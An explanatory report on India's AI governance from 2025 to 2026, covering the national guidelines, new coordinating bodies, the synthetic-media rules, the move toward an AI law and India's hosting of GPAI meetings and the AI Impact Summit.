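Ravindran's committee argued against a separate AI law "at this stage". It reasoned that most harm from AI is already illegal under laws on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime. A lender that discriminates, for example, answers to its regulator whether a clerk or a model made the decision. The committee said the state should regulate uses of AI through each sector's regulator and leave the underlying technology alone. Parliament or the ministries can amend the law where it has gaps. The committee also argued that India has a lot to gain from rapid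 adoption, and that a flexible framework would let the government step in as risks appear.

The committee did identify gaps. Copyright law may need changing so that companies can train models on large amounts of text. According to Khaitan & Co's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), the IT Act also needs work on how to classify AI companies, how to divide liability between them, and whether to extend safe harbour to AI systems. Voluntary commitments would cover much of the rest, and regulators could make some of them compulsory as the industry matured.

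The document's argument depends on enforcement, but its own description of India's regulators weakens that argument. It calls for "timely and consistent enforcement" of existing laws, then cites regulators' limited capacity and the lack of a lead regulator for new technologies as reasons for better coordination. Regulating by sector also suits some risks much better than others. The central bank is responsible for a biased lending model, but a general model that can break into computer networks doesn't fall under any one sector. Ravindran's 2026 article with Joshi later called for experts to inspect AI systems independently, which would fill part of the gap.

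Outside critics have mostly objected that the guidelines are voluntary. Subimal Bhattacharjee's *India's New AI Guidelines* credits the ministry with a real "third path" between Europe and the United States, but warns that its success will depend on implementation. *India's AI Policy Landscape*, a critique of Indian policy as a whole, finds that policy spells out the state's discretion more fully than safeguards or enforceable rights. The second criticism is more serious, because someone wrongly refused a benefit by a government system cannot sue under a voluntary framework and would have to rely on older laws, few of which deal with automated decisions. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, concludes that an Indian AI law should hold the state to the same standard as business.

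The Guidelines proposed an AI Governance Group to coordinate ministries and regulators, an expert committee to advise it, and a properly resourced AI Safety Institute for technical work. Under the action plan, these bodies come first, amendments to existing laws follow in the medium term, and new laws come last.

### The AIGEG and the TPEC

MeitY announced the coordinating body on 16 April 2026 as the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG). The "economic" part came from the government's Economic Survey, which had recommended an authority to keep the spread of AI in line with labour market conditions, according to Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw*.

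Vaishnaw chairs the group and Prasada is vice-chair. Vikaspedia, a government-run encyclopedia, gives the other eight seats from the ministry's notification:

- the principal scientific adviser;
- the chief economic adviser;
- the chief executive of NITI Aayog;
- the secretaries for telecommunications, economic affairs, and science and technology;
- a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat;
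- Krishnan, the MeitY secretary, who convenes the group.

Its terms of reference cover governance and the economy. On governance, it coordinates policy across ministries and regulators, studies emerging risks and gaps in the law, develops India's position on AI governance, and issues guidelines to hold companies accountable for breaking Indian law. On the economy, it assesses which jobs AI will affect and where, plans for the transition, and sorts uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". The membership suits the governance work better, since the labour ministry has no seat even though much of the economic work concerns jobs. The regulators whose policies the group is supposed to coordinate also have no seats.

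The AIGEG can get ministries to agree on a policy, which its members can then carry out using the powers of their own offices. It has no statutory power to fine a company, license a model or stop a release. If it marked a use of AI as "defer", a government department would probably comply because a minister had asked, but a private company could continue unless a law prohibited it.

The Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) followed on 18 April. It is a standing committee that gives the AIGEG expert advice on policy design, regulation and India's part in international forums, according to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026). It cannot give orders. Krishnan chairs it, and its members include Ravindran, Rajat Moona of IIT Gandhinagar and representatives of industry bodies such as Nasscom, the software industry's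 association, according to AskFuzz's *India develops well calibrated AI law framework*, a digest of press reports. Krishnan also sits on the AIGEG, which should make the process quick, but experts who disagree with the ministry will have to make their case through him, its top official.

No public record gives the date of a meeting of either body. But the digest, citing Business Standard, reports that both were discussing the proposed AI law, so they have presumably met in some form.

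The IndiaAI division does not report to either body, and its chief executive, Saurabh Vijay, has no seat on the AIGEG. Vaishnaw and Krishnan are the link, since they direct both the policy bodies and the ministry that runs the mission. The AIGEG could still affect the mission's spending. According to AskFuzz, the government expects the group to steer most AI funding towards a few uses that can show results within 12 to 18 months, probably in health care, agriculture and education. If so, the group will recommend the priorities and the division will still run the tenders and calls for proposals.

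### The rules that bind

The main binding AI rules are changes to the IT Rules that MeitY published on 10 February 2026 and brought into force ten days later. They cover "synthetically generated information", meaning computer-made or computer-altered audio, images or video that people could mistake for a real person or event. Routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith educational or design work are exempt (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026).

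Services that let people make or share such material must take reasonable technical steps to block unlawful fakes. They must also label lawful ones and attach metadata identifying the system that made them. Large social networks must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer with software and label synthetic uploads before publication. They have three hours to remove unlawful content after a court or government order. AZB & Partners gives the limit as two hours for certain sensitive material, including deepfakes and intimate images shared without consent.

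The penalty is again the loss of safe harbour, which means a platform that ignores the rules can face legal action over what its users posted. There is no automatic fine, and somebody still has to bring a case under another law. The threat is serious for a large social network, which carries millions of posts a day and could not defend them all, but much weaker for an anonymous website abroad.

Chatbots are a harder case because they write the content themselves. In July 2026 the opposition member Manish Tewari asked whether generative AI services count as intermediaries. Prasada answered that it depends on the service and what it does, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). That leaves companies unsure how their chatbots will be classified. A chatbot that is not an intermediary has no safe harbour to lose, so the main sanction in the rules would not apply to it, but its maker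 could not use Section 79 as a defence either. The Guidelines had noted the same gap eight months earlier.

Financial regulators can impose duties more directly. Since February 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India, which regulates the stock market, has made the firms it supervises fully responsible for any AI they use, including AI they buy from others. Nadkarni recounts that in early June 2026 the Reserve Bank gave banks until the end of the month to submit board-approved assessments of their exposure to cyberattacks by frontier AI. These orders are some of the best evidence for the committee's claim that existing regulators can act without an AI law. The claim is weaker for hospitals, schools and employers, which have no regulator as strong.

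### How Vaishnaw changed his position

Vaishnaw told Parliament in April 2023 that the government was not considering a law to regulate the growth of AI. The Guidelines took the same approach. At their launch in November 2025, Krishnan said the government had deliberately avoided prescriptive regulation for the time being, according to Mondaq's *MeitY releases India AI Governance Guidelines*. On 19 December the government told the upper house that India did not yet need a single law covering every sector.

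On 11 June 2026, Vaishnaw told the Press Trust of India that the country needed a new AI law because AI had changed the world so much since the IT Act of 2000. On 3 July, Krishnan agreed that the time for separate legislation had probably come. He said officials could prepare a draft, but he could not say when a law would appear. On 9 July, he said the ministry would start talking to interested groups and begin drafting, as Nadkarni noted in the August column.

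EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) notes that Vaishnaw did not say in October what had prompted the change. Krishnan gave a partial answer in July, when he said that the United States had been the loudest opponent of AI regulation and was now controlling access to certain frontier models (Prokerala, *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus*, 2026). American policy probably explains much of the change. An Indian minister who regulates AI no longer has to worry as much about looking stricter than Washington, and the restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview that spring had shown how little say India had over the most capable models.

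On 8 October, at the launch of a World Bank report in Delhi, Vaishnaw said the time had come to regulate AI and promised a consultation paper within a month. He said it would "form the basis for the regulations on AI" (Aryan, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*). He called safety the most important subject and spent some time on deepfakes, which lead people to believe and do the wrong things. Free Press Journal's *Govt Plans To Release Consultation Paper On AI Regulation Within A Month* (2026) also includes psychological risks among his safety concerns. He wanted the consultation paper to cover retraining too, so that workers do not fall behind as AI spreads.

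These risks closely resemble the themes of the Safe and Trusted AI pillar. On 23 October Vaishnaw went a little further, calling for human oversight of all AI systems and for the countries with the strongest AI industries to share principles for evaluating those systems.

Vaishnaw prefers a "techno-legal" remedy. He said on 8 October that AI "cannot be regulated by just having a law", so the state also needs technology to carry out what the law requires. The February rules, for example, require a label on synthetic video. The program that makes the video writes the label into the file, and the platform's software checks for it at upload. Vaishnaw wants industry to take the main responsibility for dealing with such risks, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026).

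The approach works best with companies that want to comply. Someone who makes a fake with an open-weight model on a private computer can leave the label out, and re-recording a video from a screen removes its metadata. The platform then has to detect the fake from the picture and sound alone, a difficult problem that several of the pillar's projects are working on. The technical half of the solution is less obvious for a model that can find flaws in banking software.

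Press reports over the summer suggest what a law might contain. Officials were discussing a risk framework that companies would have to follow before launching new AI services, consent for the use of data in training, and less generous safe harbour for AI developers. According to AskFuzz, one official told Business Standard that companies could not fairly escape responsibility by saying they only provide the tool. EnterpriseAM's *India draws up a unified AI regulatory framework* adds regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision. A compulsory framework for new services would be much closer to the March 2024 permission clause than anything in the Guidelines.

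The month Vaishnaw had set for the paper ended on 7 November without its publication. On 6 December Hindustan Times reported that the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, amid global concern about AI and encryption. The day before, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. That is a good reason to revise a paper on AI safety, but the paper was already four weeks late by then. If the ministry also waits for AI to settle down before consulting the public, the consultation may be delayed for a very long time.

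When the paper appears, it will only be a request for comments. A law would then need a draft bill, the Cabinet's approval and a vote in Parliament. MeitY can change the IT Rules much faster. The synthetic-media rules took less than four months from first draft to publication, whereas the non-binding Guidelines took ten. If the government wants binding AI rules soon, it will most likely start by amending the IT Rules again.

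## India as host of international AI meetings

India has hosted meetings in two series that are easy to confuse because both have produced a "New Delhi Declaration". The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) is a group of member governments with a rotating chair. The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 have no fixed membership, and a different government hosts each one. MeitY was the host ministry for India's meetings in both series.

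| Date | Place | Meeting | Who chaired or hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | New Delhi | GPAI summit | India hosted; Japan was lead chair |
| July 2024 | New Delhi | GPAI summit | India hosted as lead chair |
| February 2025 | Paris | AI Action Summit | France hosted; India was co-chair |
| 16–21 February 2026 | New Delhi | AI Impact Summit | India hosted |
| 20 February 2026 | New Delhi | GPAI Council | India hosted; Singapore and South Korea chaired |

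### The Global Partnership on AI

India was a founding member of GPAI in 2020, according to The Week's *India calls for global framework to prevent user harm* (2022). At the time, a country served as incoming support chair, then lead chair, then outgoing support chair. India was still incoming support chair when it hosted the December 2023 summit, and became lead chair for 2024.

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then minister of state at MeitY, spoke for India and told reporters that 29 members had adopted the declaration unanimously after a four-and-a-half-hour meeting, according to Rediff's *Global AI Partnership Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023). In GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), the ministers promised to keep working towards "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" in their own countries, through regulation, standards or other means. They made sustainable agriculture a priority and supported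 India's plan to give members more equal access to computing power, data and algorithms. The declaration did not commit members to any particular law or sum of money.

The ministers also promised to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity". Seven months later, at a meeting in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July with India as chair, GPAI (2024) announced an "integrated partnership" with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. The partnership kept the GPAI name, merged the two organisations' expert groups and gave every country in either body an equal say. This mattered to India, which is not an OECD member.

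Serbia won the election for the next chair, and by December, when GPAI met in Belgrade, it was sharing the job with Slovakia (GPAI, 2024). MeitY hosted the partnership's ministers again on 20 February 2026, alongside the AI Impact Summit, but GPAI (2026) names ministers from Singapore and South Korea as the co-chairs.

### Who ran the AI Impact Summit

The AI Impact Summit was the fourth in the Bletchley series and the first in a developing country. MeitY organised it, and the IndiaAI division coordinated the official documents. The foreign ministry published the summit's declaration and presumably also did much of the negotiating with other governments. Its joint secretary for cyber diplomacy, Amit Shukla, took part in a preparatory dialogue hosted by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in Delhi.

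Vaishnaw was the summit's main political spokesman. He announced its results to the press, and outlined the mission's second phase there.

Krishnan had been making the economic case for months. In a speech the previous September, which the Atlantic Council quotes, he called AI "probably the last opportunity" for Global South countries to become rich before their populations grow old. At the summit, he spoke at the second day's opening session.

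Abhishek Singh, then the mission's chief executive, publicly explained the plans before the New Delhi summit. The Financial Times had reported that India would seek agreement on a "global AI commons". According to The Decoder's *At New Delhi summit, India pushes for a global AI commons*, Singh described a repository of examples of AI in use that countries could copy, a narrower plan than sharing the technology itself. He left the mission about a month after the summit.

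### The working groups

Seven working groups, which the organisers called "chakras", did most of the preparation. They covered skills, social inclusion, safe and trusted AI, energy and resilience, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. India chaired each group alongside foreign co-chairs, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*.

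Some of the Indian chairs came from outside MeitY. Saurabh Garg, the top civil servant at the statistics ministry, led the group on AI resources, which the Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026) lists as a joint effort with Egypt and Kenya. Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog was the Indian co-chair of the group on economic growth.

Balaraman Ravindran chaired the group on safe and trusted AI, with co-chairs from Brazil and Japan. Only governments and international organisations belonged to it. In *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), a podcast interview with Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India, he recalled that the group argued about wording and mechanisms but not substance, because Brazil and Japan shared India's view that regulation should not hold back AI adoption.

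One of the two documents the group produced is the framework for the Trusted AI Commons, an online collection of tools for checking AI systems: benchmarks, auditing software, methods for reducing bias, and guides to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. A health ministry buying a diagnostic model could look there for a fairness test instead of designing one. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from a policy research centre in Kochi, describes a small secretariat in India, an informal steering group that meets twice a year, and voluntary contributors.

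The other is a guidance note on AI governance, which lists issues that a national AI policy should cover, including skills and computing power as well as regulation. Ravindran's group borrowed some of its principles from India's own AI Governance Guidelines. The note doesn't recommend a particular policy, and Ravindran said almost none of its supporters would have endorsed it if it had.

Sources disagree about what those supporters endorsed. Nidhi Singh said 22 countries endorsed the guidance note, while CPPR says 22 countries and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, endorsed the Commons. The same governments quite possibly endorsed both. CPPR names Brazil, Britain, France, Japan and Nigeria among the supporters and notes that the United States was absent.

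The working group's closed-door session at IIT Madras in December 2025 was about an "AI Safety Commons", according to CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025). By February 2026 the organisers had replaced "Safety" with "Trusted" in the name.

### What the declaration commits countries to

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers of the summit's declaration: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Earlier counts are lower because governments kept joining after the summit. There were 88 endorsers on 21 February and 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

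The list includes the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran. The United States and Britain had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier. South Africa, Nigeria and Pakistan are not on the list.

The declaration was easy to sign because it requires almost nothing. It has no deadline, budget or body to check progress. Under each of the seven themes, the signatories "recognize" or "take note of" voluntary projects. The nearest thing to a promise is that they "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity.

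The word "safety" does not appear in the statement signed in Delhi. The signatories instead endorsed "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" and recognised the importance of security, voluntary measures by industry, technical solutions and policies that allow innovation. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from Carnegie India, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's and six in the Paris statement.

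Counting uses of the word "safety" is a crude test, since a robust system is also a safer one. But the declaration also does not mention dangerous capabilities, loss of control or state testing of models before release. "Safety" covered these subjects at Bletchley Park, where governments and companies agreed that states should do such testing on the next generation of models.

The wording of the security paragraph predates the summit. It is identical in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that the Council's staff circulated to member states on 10 February, nine days before the date on the final text.

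### What the companies promised

Thirteen AI developers signed a separate document, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, along with Indian companies such as Sarvam AI, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*. They agreed to publish anonymised, aggregate data on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs and productivity. They also agreed to improve how they test their models in neglected languages and cultural settings.

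Both promises are useful to India. Ravindran argued for the usage data on the grounds that a government will struggle to plan retraining if it does not know which workers use AI and for what. The language tests are similar to work that the mission's Safe and Trusted AI pillar funds. But Anthropic and OpenAI were already publishing usage data, and neither promise restricts what a company may build or release. In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies had voluntarily committed to such restrictions, including not deploying a model if they could not keep its most severe risks below a threshold they had set.

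Ravindran called the commitments a "reasonable achievement" and acknowledged that the organisers had kept them "lightweight". Even so, two companies declined to sign.

### Attendance and investment

*India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a page from MeitY's e-governance division (NeGD), reports about 600,000 in-person attendees, more than 900,000 views of the online streams, and delegations from over 100 countries and 20 international organisations. At his closing press conference on 20 February, with a day of the exhibition left, Vaishnaw had put the number of visitors at more than 500,000. Most attendees were visiting the public exhibition and had no part in the diplomacy.

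The investment figures are harder to interpret. News On AIR (2026) reported that Vaishnaw, at the same press conference, put infrastructure pledges at more than $250 billion, with about $20 billion more in venture capital. The technology news site CIOL later gave a total of over $200 billion "announced or outlined".

In *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, an article for Fortune, Nolan (2026) reports that Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion to arrive within two years. The largest pledges, from two Indian conglomerates, cover a longer period. Reliance Industries promised $110 billion over seven years and the Adani Group promised $100 billion by 2035, so much of that $210 billion is due long after 2028. Companies also tend to announce existing plans at events like this, so the amount of new money is probably much smaller than any of the totals.

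### The argument over safety

Some of the criticism was about organisation. Nolan described delegates struggling through gridlocked streets, and some policymakers told her the event felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting. CPPR said that heads of government and technology executives had their own high-level forums, while trade unions and human rights groups did not.

The more serious complaint was that the summit paid too little attention to safety. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this appeared in the official outcome. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about these risks, was more positive. He saw any commitments at all as a good sign and hoped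 they would lead to binding agreements.

Ravindran answered that most countries have other priorities. He said existential risk is a fine topic for people who do not depend on AI for basic services. He argued that AI could give much of the Global South a first real chance of decent health care or schooling, and that opening the conversation with a tiny probability of extinction would put governments there off. He also said that more than 60% of the summit's sessions were about "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters".

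That percentage is weak evidence about safety because it also counts the sessions on access. His broader point is a good reason to add development to the agenda, and it probably helps explain why so many governments came, but it does not explain why safety had to be dropped from the declaration. The summit had room for a session on international AI safety coordination, and a sentence in the declaration on testing dangerous models would not have taken resources away from development projects such as clinics.

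American policy may be a better explanation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his speech at the summit, and the United States might not have signed a text with more about safety. India was also moving closer to Washington. Nolan reported that on the sidelines of the summit it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains. Tech Policy Press' *What India's push for global digital repositories tells us* makes the related argument that India favours shared online libraries because they let it lead the Global South without commitments that could damage its relations with any country. This explanation rests on circumstantial evidence, but it would account for both the long list of signatories and the weak text.

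### Since the summit

The Trusted AI Commons still lacked an adequate budget in June 2026, when Ravindran said that his colleagues were gathering material and would announce it soon. It had no money to develop new tests, so it would begin by collecting tests that others had made. The OECD had agreed to feature its contents, and GPAI's members had planned in February to contribute tools, so the two series of meetings overlap on this project. The Global AI Impact Commons, the library of examples that Abhishek Singh had described, was further along and already had several case studies.

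At the summit, India also announced a target of 100,000 GPUs by the end of 2026, well over twice what the mission had in June.

Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.
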